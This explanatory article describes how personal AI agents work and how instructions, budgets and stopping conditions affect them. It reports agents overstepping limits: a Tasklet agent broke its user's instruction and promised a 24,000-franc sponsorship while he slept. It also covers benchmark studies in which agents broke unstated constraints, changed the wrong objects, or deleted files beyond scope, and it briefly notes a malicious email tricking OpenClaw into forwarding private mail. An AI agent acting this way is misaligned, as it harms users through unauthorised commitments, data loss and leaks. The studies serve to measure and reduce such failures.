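# Personal AI agents: how task instructions, budgets and stopping conditions shape success and harm

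## What a personal AI agent is and what its user sets

A personal AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps for one person, using that person's accounts, messages, files or money. For example, it can compare flights, fill in the airline's form, pay, and add the trip to the calendar, while a chatbot only answers questions about flights and leaves the booking to the user. A personal agent can also keep working after its user closes the conversation. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) likens one such agent to a "digital secretary".

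People give these agents a task and the access needed to do it. How well that works depends partly on the AI model and partly on what the user or the product's designer decides beforehand: what the instruction contains, how much money or time the agent may use, whom it may contact, and when it has to stop.

### How personal agents reached the public in 2026

OpenClaw, the program that made such agents popular, is free software that people run on their own computer or in the cloud. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the UN University Campus Computing Centre, recounts that it was briefly renamed Moltbot after trademark pressure, then OpenClaw. It spread widely from late January 2026, and by March it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. In August, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the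 maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. A star is a bookmark, so these numbers measure interest rather than how many people run the program.

Instinct, a startup's product, followed in the summer. Users text or phone it instead of using an app, and they need an invitation, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Instinct?* (2026). It passed 100,000 users within weeks, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom cited in Lebanon24's *من شركة ناشئة إلى تقييم 10 مليارات دولار.. ما قصة إنستنت؟*. The company had published no newer total by November 22.

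In September two companies with very large existing audiences joined in. Meta launched Muse in the United States and Canada on September 8, and more than 10 million people there set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But only a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week around the start of October, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Later that month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of users used Muse daily and that shopping was the most common purpose, as Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports. Muse reached the United Kingdom in November.

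OpenAI's agents, called Dots, also appeared in September, at first mainly for customers on plans costing $100 a month or more. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20 plan. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) gives figures of 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. These cover ChatGPT as a whole, so they show Dots' potential reach rather than how many people have one.

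### The parts of an agent

A personal AI agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot send an email or open a file on its own. It needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it information, runs its tools and controls when it starts and stops. OpenClaw is a harness that runs as one long-lived program between the user's chat apps, the tools and whichever model the user has chosen, so two people who both use OpenClaw may be relying on quite different models.

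Tools are the actions the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file, running a command, operating a web browser or sending a message. What an agent can do with them also depends on which accounts it can use. A browser tool can look up a restaurant without any logins, and if it has the user's email and a saved card, it can also book a table and pay the deposit. Commercial agents usually work on a separate machine instead of the user's own. Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual computer, according to NDTV Profit's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's New Muse Wearables Bring 'Personal Superintelligence' Within Reach* (2026). Dots have one too, and can connect to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services. Using a separate machine contains damage to files, but it doesn't prevent harm from an email that the agent sends from the user's real account.

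The model's working memory is called its *context*. OpenClaw's documentation page *Context* defines this as everything the harness sends to the model for a run, including standing instructions, the conversation so far, earlier tool calls and their results, and attachments. The context has a maximum size, measured in *tokens*, the chunks of text that a model processes. OpenClaw estimates about four characters to a token. In its sample readout for a model with room for 32,000 tokens, the standing instructions take about 9,600 and the technical descriptions of the tools about 8,000. Many models have far more room, but long tasks fill that too. The harness may then replace older history with a shorter summary, which is called *context compaction*.

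Nothing outside the context can influence what the model does next. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* calls how the context is assembled the most consequential engineering decision in such a system. For example, OpenClaw's harness loads several text files of instructions into every run and shortens any file longer than a set limit, 20,000 characters by default. In the sample readout, one file loses more than half its text. The harness can add a warning that it has cut something, but the model still doesn't receive any rules in the missing part.

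An agent needs *memory* on disk to keep anything after a conversation ends. OpenClaw stores it in plain text files that the user can open and edit. One file holds operating instructions. Another, according to the unofficial guide Claw Times, holds lasting facts, preferences and decisions, and the harness loads it at the start of each private chat. Instinct can similarly reuse the budget, preferred flight times and type of hotel that a user gave for one holiday when it plans the next, according to Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*. This saves typing, but the agent may apply last year's budget to this year's trip without the user noticing. Such a memory is easier to correct in a text file than elsewhere. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users can ask a Dot not to use certain information but cannot delete a single memory, so they must delete the whole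 Dot to clear what it has retained.

The last part is the timer, which OpenClaw calls the heartbeat. It makes the agent act when nobody has written to it. By default it fires every 30 minutes, or every hour with some types of Anthropic login, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. At each beat, the harness sends the model a fixed message telling it to read a short checklist file and follow it. If nothing needs attention, the model answers with an all-clear code, which the harness discards, so the user sees nothing. The harness skips the beat if the checklist file is empty. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Unless the user sets active hours, the timer also runs all night, which at the 30-minute default means 48 unprompted runs a day.

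### One cycle of work

In its announcement of version 2.0, the OpenClaw project suggests a simple first job: watch the inbox for emails from the children's school and send a message on Telegram, a chat app, when something important arrives. Suppose a parent types that instruction and asks the agent to add the job to its checklist.

At the next heartbeat, the harness assembles the context, including the checklist and the list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model forms a plan, perhaps only a line or two long, to look for new school mail and decide whether any of it matters. It then either writes a reply, which ends the run, or requests a *tool call*, a structured piece of text that names a tool and the details to use with it. Here it requests a search of the inbox. The harness runs the search and adds the result, say three emails, to the context. The model then requests to open the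 email headed "Homework due Thursday", and the harness returns the text. The model writes a two-line alert, which the harness delivers to Telegram if the parent has chosen Telegram as the destination. By default, OpenClaw doesn't deliver heartbeat replies anywhere. Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software also describes returning each tool result to the model.

An error can multiply at two points in this cycle. Within a run, each step builds on the result of the last. If the model mistakes an advertisement, such as a tutoring company's newsletter, for a school email, it may open the links, read the offers and draft a summary before the parent sees anything. Between runs, the timer restarts the same job from the same checklist. If the agent fails to record which emails it has already reported, it will send the same homework alert every half hour, or 16 times between 11 p.m. and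 7 a.m. If the parent had asked for alerts to all 20 families in the class, the same error would produce 320 messages overnight.

The number of actions an agent takes between human checks matters as much as its error rate. The new activity view for Dots lists what an agent is doing and lets the user stop a task, which helps once the user opens it.

### What the user or designer sets

The table lists the settings that shape such a job, with the school inbox as the example. The user sets some of them, and the company that built the product sets others.

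| Setting | What it fixes | In the school-inbox job |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the user wants | Hear about homework and events that need preparation |
| Context | Background the agent needs to read the goal correctly | The children's names and classes, the school's email address |
| Constraints | What the agent must do or avoid on the way | Never reply to the school |
| Budget | A cap on what the agent may use up: money, messages, steps, time or tokens | At most three alerts a day |
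| Permissions | The accounts, files and tools within the agent's reach | Read one inbox, write to one Telegram chat |
| Approvals | The user's consent to an action before it happens | Ask before adding anything to the family calendar |
| Stopping conditions | When the agent ends its work or waits for the user | End on the last day of term; wait if the login fails |

The goal, the context and the constraints together make up the *task specification*, which is everything the agent is told about the task. Here "context" means the background the user supplies, but in this field the word can also mean everything in the model's working memory, which includes that background. A task is *underspecified* when one of the three parts is missing or open to several readings. For example, "something important" is underspecified because a parent who means homework and a parent who means illness in the class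 would both type it.

A permission determines what the agent can reach, while an approval concerns an action within that reach. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026), a Dots user states a goal, connects apps and chooses which operations to delegate, and the agent still asks before important actions. Users can also approve all similar actions in advance, and in December OpenAI reduced how often Dots asks again about operations a user has already allowed. One common form of permission is an *allowlist*, which limits the agent to the people, sites or actions listed. A Telegram allowlist with one name on it would have stopped those 320 messages from reaching the other families.

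Budgets and stopping conditions often exist for the provider's benefit. Dots come with a daily usage allowance, which OpenAI has temporarily raised, according to Gulf News' *From finding deals to tracking bills*. The allowance limits how much of OpenAI's computing power an agent uses, but not how much money it spends in a shop. OpenClaw aborts an ordinary run after 48 hours by default, and a heartbeat run after at most 10 minutes unless the user has set another limit, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. The 48-hour limit is a sensible cut-off for a process that hangs, but it doesn't help a user who wants the agent to stop after one purchase.

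### Stated constraints and enforced limits

Any of these rules can take two forms. A *stated constraint* is given to the agent in words and works only if the model retains and follows it. An *enforced limit* is applied by software outside the model, regardless of what the model does.

OpenClaw's heartbeat has both a stated constraint and an enforced limit. The stated constraint is a line in the fixed message sent at every beat: "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." The model will probably comply, but nothing forces it to. The enforced limit is the active hours. If the user sets them from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m., the harness skips every beat outside that window, so the limit doesn't depend on the model's compliance.

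The harness can enforce rules because the model acts only through it. In OpenClaw, a programmer can add a check, called a hook, that runs before every tool call and can block it. Another hook can cancel an outgoing message. If one hook blocks a call, a later hook cannot unblock it. If the model requests the call again, even with a persuasive reason, the hook will apply the same rule.

Stated constraints and enforced limits fail in different ways. A stated constraint can drop out of the context, or the model can misread it or give it less weight than the goal. But users can state constraints that are hard to program, such as "don't bother my sister unless it matters". An enforced limit covers only the actions its author anticipated. For example, blocking the email tool does not stop an agent with a browser from sending email through a webmail page. Enforced limits can also block actions the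 user would want, as when a $50 cap stops a sensible $60 purchase as well as a foolish one.

Some safeguards fall between the two. According to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026), Meta says that Muse cannot buy anything or send an email without the user's approval, and that a separate "security agent" checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted. Because this check runs outside the agent that does the shopping, it still applies if that agent loses track of the permissions. But if the security agent is also a language model, it can misjudge a case and allow an action the user has not permitted.

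The two forms matter because an agent's work has two separate measures. *Completion* is whether the task got done, and *compliance* is whether the agent kept the constraints while doing it. Suppose the parent gets the homework alert on time, but the agent has also written to the teacher to ask for the worksheet, against the rule in the table. The agent completed the task but did not comply. An agent that never opens the inbox breaks no rules, but it never sends the alert either. A test that records only whether the alert arrived would give full marks to the agent that wrote to the teacher.

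An agent can also follow every stated constraint and still do more than the user asked. It might read about a school trip in one of the emails and sign the child up for it. No rule forbade that, and the parent may even be pleased, but it is still *overreach*, an action beyond what the user asked for or authorized, taken in the course of an ordinary task. To rule it out with a constraint, the parent would have had to foresee the sign-up. Permission only to read one inbox and write to one chat would have ruled it out even if nobody had foreseen it.

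## Two negotiations left to agents, a car and a conference speech

Around January 2026, two users asked their agents to contact strangers, bargain with them in writing and come back with a deal. AJ Stuyvenberg, a developer, wanted a car at a good price. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, wanted to give a speech at the World Economic Forum, the yearly meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, Switzerland. Stuyvenberg reported saving about $4,200, while Heyneman woke up to a bill for 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000.

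Heyneman's agent went against what he had told it, so better wording on Stuyvenberg's part cannot fully explain why the two negotiations turned out differently.

### Two cars

Stuyvenberg used OpenClaw, then still called Clawdbot, and published a detailed account of the purchase. Mason retold it soon afterwards in *You Could Use AI to Negotiate Your Next Car Purchase*. In Mason's version, Stuyvenberg told the agent to look up fair prices on Reddit, contact eight to ten local dealers, collect their quotes, play the dealers against each other and negotiate the best price.

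The agent filled in the contact forms on the dealers' websites. When a dealer replied by email, the agent answered with a competing quote. It could draw on every exchange, while each dealer had only its own. Some dealers phoned or texted instead, which the agent could not handle well, so Stuyvenberg helped steer them back to email. He therefore had some contact with the negotiation during those days, though Mason doesn't say how often he read the emails. After three days they had a deal, and Stuyvenberg went to the showroom to sign the paperwork.

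The agent probably had the technical means to accept an offer by itself. James Stanley, who wrote a small alternative to OpenClaw, points out that OpenClaw's harness runs commands without asking the user's permission. Unless Stuyvenberg had added a check, nothing in the software would have stopped the agent from emailing a dealer "we'll take it". But the agent could not sign the contract in the showroom, so if it had accepted a bad price on the second day, Stuyvenberg could probably still have walked away after an awkward conversation with the dealer.

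Another developer gave the same job to Claude, Anthropic's model, using its desktop app and an extension that let it control his browser. AI Productivity's *Developer Uses Claude's Browser Control to Negotiate $2,000 Off a New Car* reports that he directed it to more than 20 California dealers and asked for at least $3,000 off the manufacturer's suggested price of a 2026 Volkswagen Golf R. Claude found the names of general managers and sales managers on the dealers' websites. The final price was a little over $2,000 below the suggested price, which fell short of the target in his instruction.

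Two of his other choices were useful, though. He said he preferred to deal only by email, which addressed in advance the problem Stuyvenberg had to handle during the negotiation. He also set up a separate email address for the purchase. Mason recommends this as a security measure because researchers had shown that a malicious email could trick OpenClaw into forwarding a user's private mail to an attacker.

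CarEdge sells a similar service for $50 a month. The customer enters a type of car and a price range, and an agent contacts the dealers. According to KGTV's *AI car-buying service CarEdge helps shoppers save money, skip dealership pressure*, customers can read the conversations and compare prices on a dashboard, then choose whether to go ahead. The buyer and dealer complete the paperwork themselves. CarEdge's service is designed to leave the final commitment to the buyer after the agent has bargained, as the ordinary routine of buying a car did for Stuyvenberg.

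### The speaking slot

Heyneman used Tasklet, an agent from the San Francisco startup Shortwave. One evening before bed, he sent it a message asking it to arrange a speech at the forum, according to The Star's *AI agents*, a reprint of a New York Times article. The article paraphrases the request, so it doesn't give the exact wording of his instructions, including the one the agent broke.

While Heyneman slept, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event and texted them. It tried to negotiate a speaking slot or, failing that, coffee with people he wanted to meet. San Francisco is nine hours behind Switzerland, so much of his night overlapped with the Swiss working day. By the time he woke, the agent had finished a long conversation with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 francs for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman seems not to have looked at the exchange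 until then.

When he told the organizers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600), or about 15% of the original bill, just to attend. Nobody knows whether he could have attended for less if he had written to the organizers himself.

The agent may not have achieved the goal either. That same week, Hoffman (2026) interviewed Heyneman for *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail* about an unrelated mishap. Swiss police had detained him after he left a prototype, a black cube with wires coming out, unattended in a hotel. He told Hoffman that the detention made him miss the Webit Trust Roundtable, for which he had paid €1,800. The interview doesn't mention the agent or the sponsorship, so it's unclear whether this payment was part of the €4,000. Neither article describes him giving a speech.

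Inexperience is also harder to blame, because Heyneman told Hoffman in the interview that he had been one of the top users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, in 2025, with 43,000 agent runs. But a programmer can usually review a coding agent's work before anyone else relies on it, and someone used to that may be too relaxed about an agent that texts strangers.

### Wording and the power to commit

Andrew Lee, who founded the company behind Tasklet, told CBS News in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* that such problems can arise when a user's prompt contains conflicting instructions. Lee has an interest in this explanation, since the alternative is that his product disobeyed a clear instruction. The explanation is still plausible, because a free speaking slot at Davos is hard to get.

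Swissinfo's *The price of having a say on AI in Davos* reports that access to the forum and its side events is by invitation, and that some companies and countries pay more than $1 million to turn a shop there into a showcase for the week. Flights and five nights in the most modest lodgings for two people cost a small Canadian think tank 9,000 Canadian dollars. Heyneman sent his request in January, the month of the forum, so the agent had at most a few weeks to find him a slot, and paying for one may have been the easiest way left to get it.

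Suppose he had asked for a speaking slot and also told the agent not to spend money without asking him. These instructions conflict only if the agent has to succeed before morning. Otherwise, it could have followed both by noting the sponsor's offer and waiting for him to wake up. If the prompt had made that clear, the agent might have waited. But he would still have been relying on the agent to follow a stated constraint, and it had already broken one.

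Lee told the New York Times that users might let an agent draft any number of emails but prevent it from sending any without checking with them first. If Heyneman had given the same instructions to an agent that could only write drafts, he would have found an unsent message accepting the sponsorship and could have deleted it.

The car purchase can be altered in the same way. Suppose Stuyvenberg gave nearly the same instruction for a holiday: research fair prices, contact eight to ten hotels, play their quotes against each other and get the best price. The agent also has a saved card, and the cheapest rate is non-refundable. "Get the best price" doesn't specify whether the agent should pay. It could easily book the wrong week, and there would be no showroom visit where he could notice the mistake. These are thought experiments rather than measurements, but in both, nearly the same wording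 leads to a different outcome.

An agent can also commit its user to a payment without having access to money. In its headline on Heyneman's story, the Star told readers not to give agents the credit card. Matt Kropp, an AI expert at Boston Consulting Group, similarly told CBS News that an agent could buy a car but that he wouldn't hand it his card. This is sensible advice, but withholding a card would probably not have helped Heyneman, who was billed because his agent had promised a payment in writing. A spending cap on a card doesn't cover such promises either.

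How much such a promise matters depends partly on who receives it. Car dealers are used to deals falling through before anyone signs, and they sometimes back out themselves. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) describes a dealer who withdrew an offer from the dealership's own AI chatbot because it was too good. The Davos organizers, however, took the agent's promise seriously enough to threaten Heyneman with exclusion.

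Stuyvenberg's main protection was therefore that buying a car requires the buyer's signature, and he would have had it even with a careless instruction. But it protected him only against a bad purchase. An agent can weaken its user's bargaining position without committing to anything, for example by telling a dealer the most the user is willing to pay. The user can reduce this risk by adding "don't reveal my maximum" to the instruction or by leaving the figure out.

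The two cases also differ in other ways, which the table lists.

| | The car | The speaking slot |
|---|---|---|
| Software | OpenClaw | Tasklet |
| Method | The user specified it: online research, eight to ten dealers, competing quotes | The agent apparently chose whom to contact |
| Money and the goal | A lower price was the goal | Paying was a way to reach the goal |
| The user's part | Stepped in during the three days | Asleep |
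| Final commitment | The user's signature, in person | The agent's written promise |
| Result | A reported saving of about $4,200 | A bill for 24,000 francs, then a payment of nearly €4,000 |

Whether spending money advances the goal may matter as much as whether the agent has the power to commit. In a price negotiation, every step toward the goal also saves the user money, so an agent that pursues the goal too hard will mostly annoy the dealers. In Davos, the agent got closer to its goal by spending money. The Golf R purchase doesn't help separate these explanations, because it was also a price negotiation.

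Still, the two explanations lead to similar advice. A user can't always choose a goal that happens to save money, but can usually decide whether the agent may send the message that closes the deal. That decision matters most when spending more would make the task easier.

### What such stories can support

Both accounts rest largely on what the users reported. Hoffman checked Heyneman's detention against his release ticket from the police. The New York Times article cites no comparable document for the sponsorship and prints none of the agent's messages. Without the full instruction and the messages, an outsider can't tell whether the agent misread a rule, lost track of it or judged the speech more important.

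Details also change in the retelling. OpenClaw Hunt's *AI Car Negotiation Agent* (2026) describes what appears to be Stuyvenberg's purchase as involving "zero manual effort", although the same page lists reporting the final deal for approval among the agent's functions. In Mason's version, the buyer helped redirect calls and texts and signed the papers in person, steps that anyone copying him would need to know about. CBS News reported the request and the fee in the Davos story but left out that the agent had gone against Heyneman's instructions, so readers could easily conclude that he had forgotten to set a limit.

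Striking results also get more attention than ordinary ones. A buyer whose agent wrote to ten dealers and got the advertised price would have had little reason to post about it. freeCodeCamp credits Stuyvenberg's account with making people notice OpenClaw. The programmer Simon Willison cited the account as an example of the value people were getting by "throwing caution to the wind", but admitted that he had not been brave enough to install the software. Reece (2026) was already quoting that remark on January 30.

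The press covers failures in the same way. The New York Times article that opens with Heyneman also mentions a researcher whose agent started deleting thousands of her emails. The article gives only a short passage to a software engineer in Berkeley who uses an agent to pay parking tickets and text restaurants, though his experience may well be more typical. Nobody can calculate a success rate from such stories, because nobody knows how many similar attempts went unreported.

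The size of a saving depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a car has a list price of $50,000, the agent gets it for $45,800, and the same dealers would have accepted $47,000 from anyone who emailed three of them. The buyer has saved $4,200 against the list price but only $1,200 compared with sending the emails. The first figure is easy to report, but finding the second would require sending human buyers and agents to comparable dealers for the same car at about the same time.

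Sellers of negotiation services publish average savings, which are a little more informative than single stories. In *This 30-year-old CEO says his AI negotiator can successfully haggle*, Smith (2025) reported that CarEdge's chief executive, Zach Shefska, claims AI can negotiate better car deals than most people. Shefska told KGTV that about 2,500 people had used the service and that it saved a little over $1,500 per transaction. Stuyvenberg saved nearly three times that amount, if the two figures are comparable. But Shefska's average comes from the company, and it may leave out customers who never bought a car.

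Professional negotiators also report large savings. Car Haggle Helper (2026), a concierge service that bargains with dealers for buyers, claims an average of $5,847 off advertised prices. It agrees on a starting price with each client beforehand and charges a percentage of the reduction from that price, so a higher starting price increases both its reported savings and its fee. Its average is higher than Stuyvenberg's $4,200, but the cars and starting prices differ, so this doesn't show that people negotiate better than agents. Stuyvenberg's result also doesn't show that his agent saved more than he would have by writing the emails himself.

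## What goes wrong when the goal, the context or the constraints are left out

We can't tell from Heyneman's story whether a fuller instruction would have saved him the trouble, because his agent did the job only once, from one message. In 2026, three research teams gave agents the same jobs many times and changed only the wording, mostly with office and programming tasks. In the largest experiment, agents with an unclear goal usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. Agents that weren't given the constraints finished as often as agents that were, but they broke at least one constraint in about 95% of runs. A user might not notice this, because the finished work could still look perfect.

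### Seven versions of each task

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks from two existing test collections, such as scheduling a meeting, reporting sales figures and setting the permissions of a shared folder. They wrote one complete instruction and six incomplete ones for each task. Three of the six each leave out one part, either the goal, the context or the constraints. The other three keep that part but word it so that an agent could reasonably read it in several ways.

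One task, for example, is to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal replaces this with a request for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with a missing goal includes the file's location and some restrictions but no request. In the sales task, the complete instruction limits the agent to data from one authoritative source. The version with ambiguous context refers to the "available task sources" instead.

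The researchers tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, including OpenClaw, for a total of 20 agents. Each agent attempted every version of every task three times. This produced 20,160 runs, or 2,880 for each type of instruction. The harness stopped any run that took longer than five minutes.

Scripts then scored each run for completion by checking whether the agent had produced the required result and taken the required steps. They scored compliance by searching the log of its actions for anything the *complete* instruction ruled out, such as opening private account data or stored passwords.

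| Instruction | Completion | Compliance | Both | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
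| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

Unclear goals reduced completion the most, by 57.2 percentage points on average across the ambiguous and missing versions. Most of these failures did no harm. With the goal missing, the agent neither finished the task nor broke a rule in 80.0% of runs, and in some of those runs it stopped to ask what the user wanted. The scoring may also overstate how much worse the results were for a user. An agent that responded to "a suitable summary" with a good description of the file still failed, because the script checked for a line count.

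Ambiguous context also cut completion, by 51.3 points, and increased token use more than any other gap, to 69% above the level with complete instructions. Huang and colleagues think that much of the increase came from finding and comparing possible sources. One agent they examined more closely, GLM-5.3 in OpenAI's Codex harness, consulted irrelevant sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% of runs with complete instructions. A parent who has three email accounts and doesn't say which one the school writes to might pay for a similar search at every heartbeat.

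When the constraints were left out, completion stayed at 77.5%, but compliance fell to 4.7%. None of the 2,880 runs both finished the task and stayed within the limits.

Reading an agent's output may not be enough to tell whether it opened secret material it didn't need, because the output can look perfect either way. In one task, the larger DeepSeek model wrote a report on a website's access logs 12 times, across two harnesses, with either complete instructions or ambiguous constraints. All 12 reports were byte-for-byte identical, although the agent had opened unneeded secret material in some of the runs.

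### What the 4.7% measures

The scripts scored the agents against rules the agents had never received, so the 4.7% does not measure disobedience. When the same agents received the rules, they followed them in 98.7% of runs. Those runs lasted five minutes at most, and agents can lose track of a constraint during longer work, which a later section covers.

The figure does measure how often an agent happens to stay within limits the user hasn't stated, which matters to users. But Huang and colleagues also made those limits unusually easy to cross. In the complete version of the meeting task, one tool's description warns that the tool exports privileged material, exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. In the version without constraints, the description reads "Get the complete validation packet for this task." The instruction also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material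 that appears useful" before finishing, so a human assistant would probably open the packet too.

The researchers therefore removed the prohibition, removed the warning on the tool and added an invitation, all at once in this task. Their guide for writing the versions allowed such invitations but didn't require them, so other tasks may differ. Nobody can tell from the results how much of the 94-point fall in compliance came from removing the prohibition alone. A test that left the tool descriptions unchanged would measure that, and the fall would probably be smaller.

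The versions with ambiguous constraints are a little closer to ordinary life. In the meeting task, the ambiguous version still told the agent not to retrieve clearly secret material, but described the sensitive tools as part of the final submission. Across all tasks, compliance with ambiguous constraints was 46.6%. In 55.6% of the combinations of task and agent, the agent complied in at least one of its three runs, but it complied in all three in only 36.7%. In almost a fifth of the combinations, then, the agent complied in some runs but not others, so a user who saw it comply once could have seen it fail to comply in another run.

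The tests' design affects how far compliance fell, but it explains less about why completion stayed high. Agents rarely need to stay out of a private file to reach the goal, so they can finish the job whether or not they respect that limit. The school-inbox agent also delivered its homework alert on time, even though it wrote to the teacher.

### Why asking would have repaired little

An agent can fill a gap in its instructions by asking about it. In AM-Bench, agents asked at least one question in 31.8% of runs where the goal was missing, 15.6% where context was missing, and only 4.9% where constraints were missing.

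Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. For every run in which the agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result on the same task with complete instructions. When the goal was missing, this raised the share of runs that both finished and complied from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, it raised that share from zero to 3.2%, and the share that complied, whether or not they finished, from 4.7% to 9.4%.

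The second improvement is small because agents seldom asked, even though answers could have helped. In the few runs where an agent with missing constraints did ask, the estimated success rate was 64.8%. That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes a complete answer and ignores any violation the agent committed before asking.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a missing goal stops the work, which gives the agent an obvious question to ask the user. When a constraint is missing, the agent can still have a tool, a plan and a way to finish, and nothing in particular suggests that the user would object.

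The harness also affected how often agents asked for clarification. Across the six kinds of incomplete instruction, they asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and 8.5% in OpenClaw. The two OpenAI models had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the lowest with incomplete ones. Tests that use only complete instructions are therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle incomplete ones.

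### Vague targets and vague intentions

AM-Bench groups background facts and the object that the agent should act on into one category, context. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the object. Its test, UnderSpecBench, contains 69 maintenance jobs on software systems, such as deleting old copies of code or silencing an alert. Each job is based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior.

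The researchers wrote 32 versions of every instruction, 2,208 in total, by varying three features: how clearly the instruction states the action (the intent), how precisely it identifies the object (the target), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared live system. The most precise targets give the object's full, unique name, while the least precise use a phrase like "the old one", which fits several objects. The agents could act without confirmation, and a script compared the system before and after each run.

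The table covers only runs in which the agent acted. An agent could change the wrong object and exceed its scope in the same run, so the last two columns overlap.

| Instruction | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong object | Beyond the necessary scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target fully named | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target at its vaguest | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent fully stated | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
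| Intent at its vaguest | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |

Each row averages over every level of the other features, so many instructions with a fully stated intent still had a vague target. That is why they led to the correct action only about half the time.

Agents did more damage when it was unclear which object the user meant than when it was unclear what the user wanted done. An agent can often work out the intended action if only one object fits the description, but when several fit, the agents tended to pick a plausible one and go ahead. In a calendar with two dentist appointments, for example, "cancel the dentist" is a clear order that could remove the wrong one, while "sort out Thursday's dentist appointment" leaves the action vague but identifies a single entry.

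AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench count a wrong guess differently, which may explain their seemingly conflicting results. In AM-Bench, compliance stayed above 91% even when the context was missing, but an agent that relied on the wrong sales data mostly just failed to complete the report. In UnderSpecBench, the agent deletes or changes whatever it picks, so a wrong choice causes harm directly. Personal agents do both kinds of work. An agent that reads the wrong email wastes some tokens, but if it replies to the wrong one, it may embarrass the user.

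Ji and colleagues also found that higher stakes barely changed what the agents did. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread through a shared live system. The quality of their actions was almost the same. The researchers compared only two levels of stakes, so a more dramatic warning might have an effect. But users shouldn't assume that an agent will be more careful just because a task is important.

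The paper's abstract gives 55.8–67.8% as the share of runs in which an agent crossed at least one boundary, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those in which it stopped or asked, the range was 27.0–46.3%, depending on the agent.

#### More questions, about as many violations

UnderSpecBench also shows how much the harness can affect how often a model asks questions. OpenAI's small model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% in OpenCode, which works with models from many companies. In OpenCode it more often ended with a plan or a trial run instead. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more explicit way to ask, but they did not test this.

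The paper advises users to choose a harness with a built-in tool for asking questions, but its results only partly support this. The model asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode, yet it crossed a boundary about as often, in 32.6% of runs compared with 32.2%. It also did exactly the right thing less often, in 15.5% of runs in Codex and 25.3% in OpenCode. Answers might have changed that, but when the model asked a question, the run ended without a reply.

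An agent's behavior also depends on its model. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. DeepSeek-v4 also acted most often of the five agents and had the most correct actions and the most violations, so a test that counted only correct actions would have ranked it first.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not consistently as the intent did. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a missing target leads to a question with a short list of possible answers, such as which of four folders the user means. Vague intent doesn't provide such a list. Neither does a missing constraint, which fits the low rate of questions in AM-Bench.

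### Taking out the statement of scope

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents overreach on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of a database password. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, so the password was lost along with the junk.

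The OverEager-Gen test includes 76 scenarios, each in two versions. The versions are identical except that one contains a passage headed "Scope of consent", which states what the user has authorized. The researchers ran both versions in Claude Code with three different models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overreach with the scope statement | Overreach without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
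| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The paper's abstract highlights the increase from 0.0% to 17.1% in Claude Code, which was measured with GLM-4.6, a model from a developer other than Anthropic. With Anthropic's own model, the statement reduced overreach to 3.9%.

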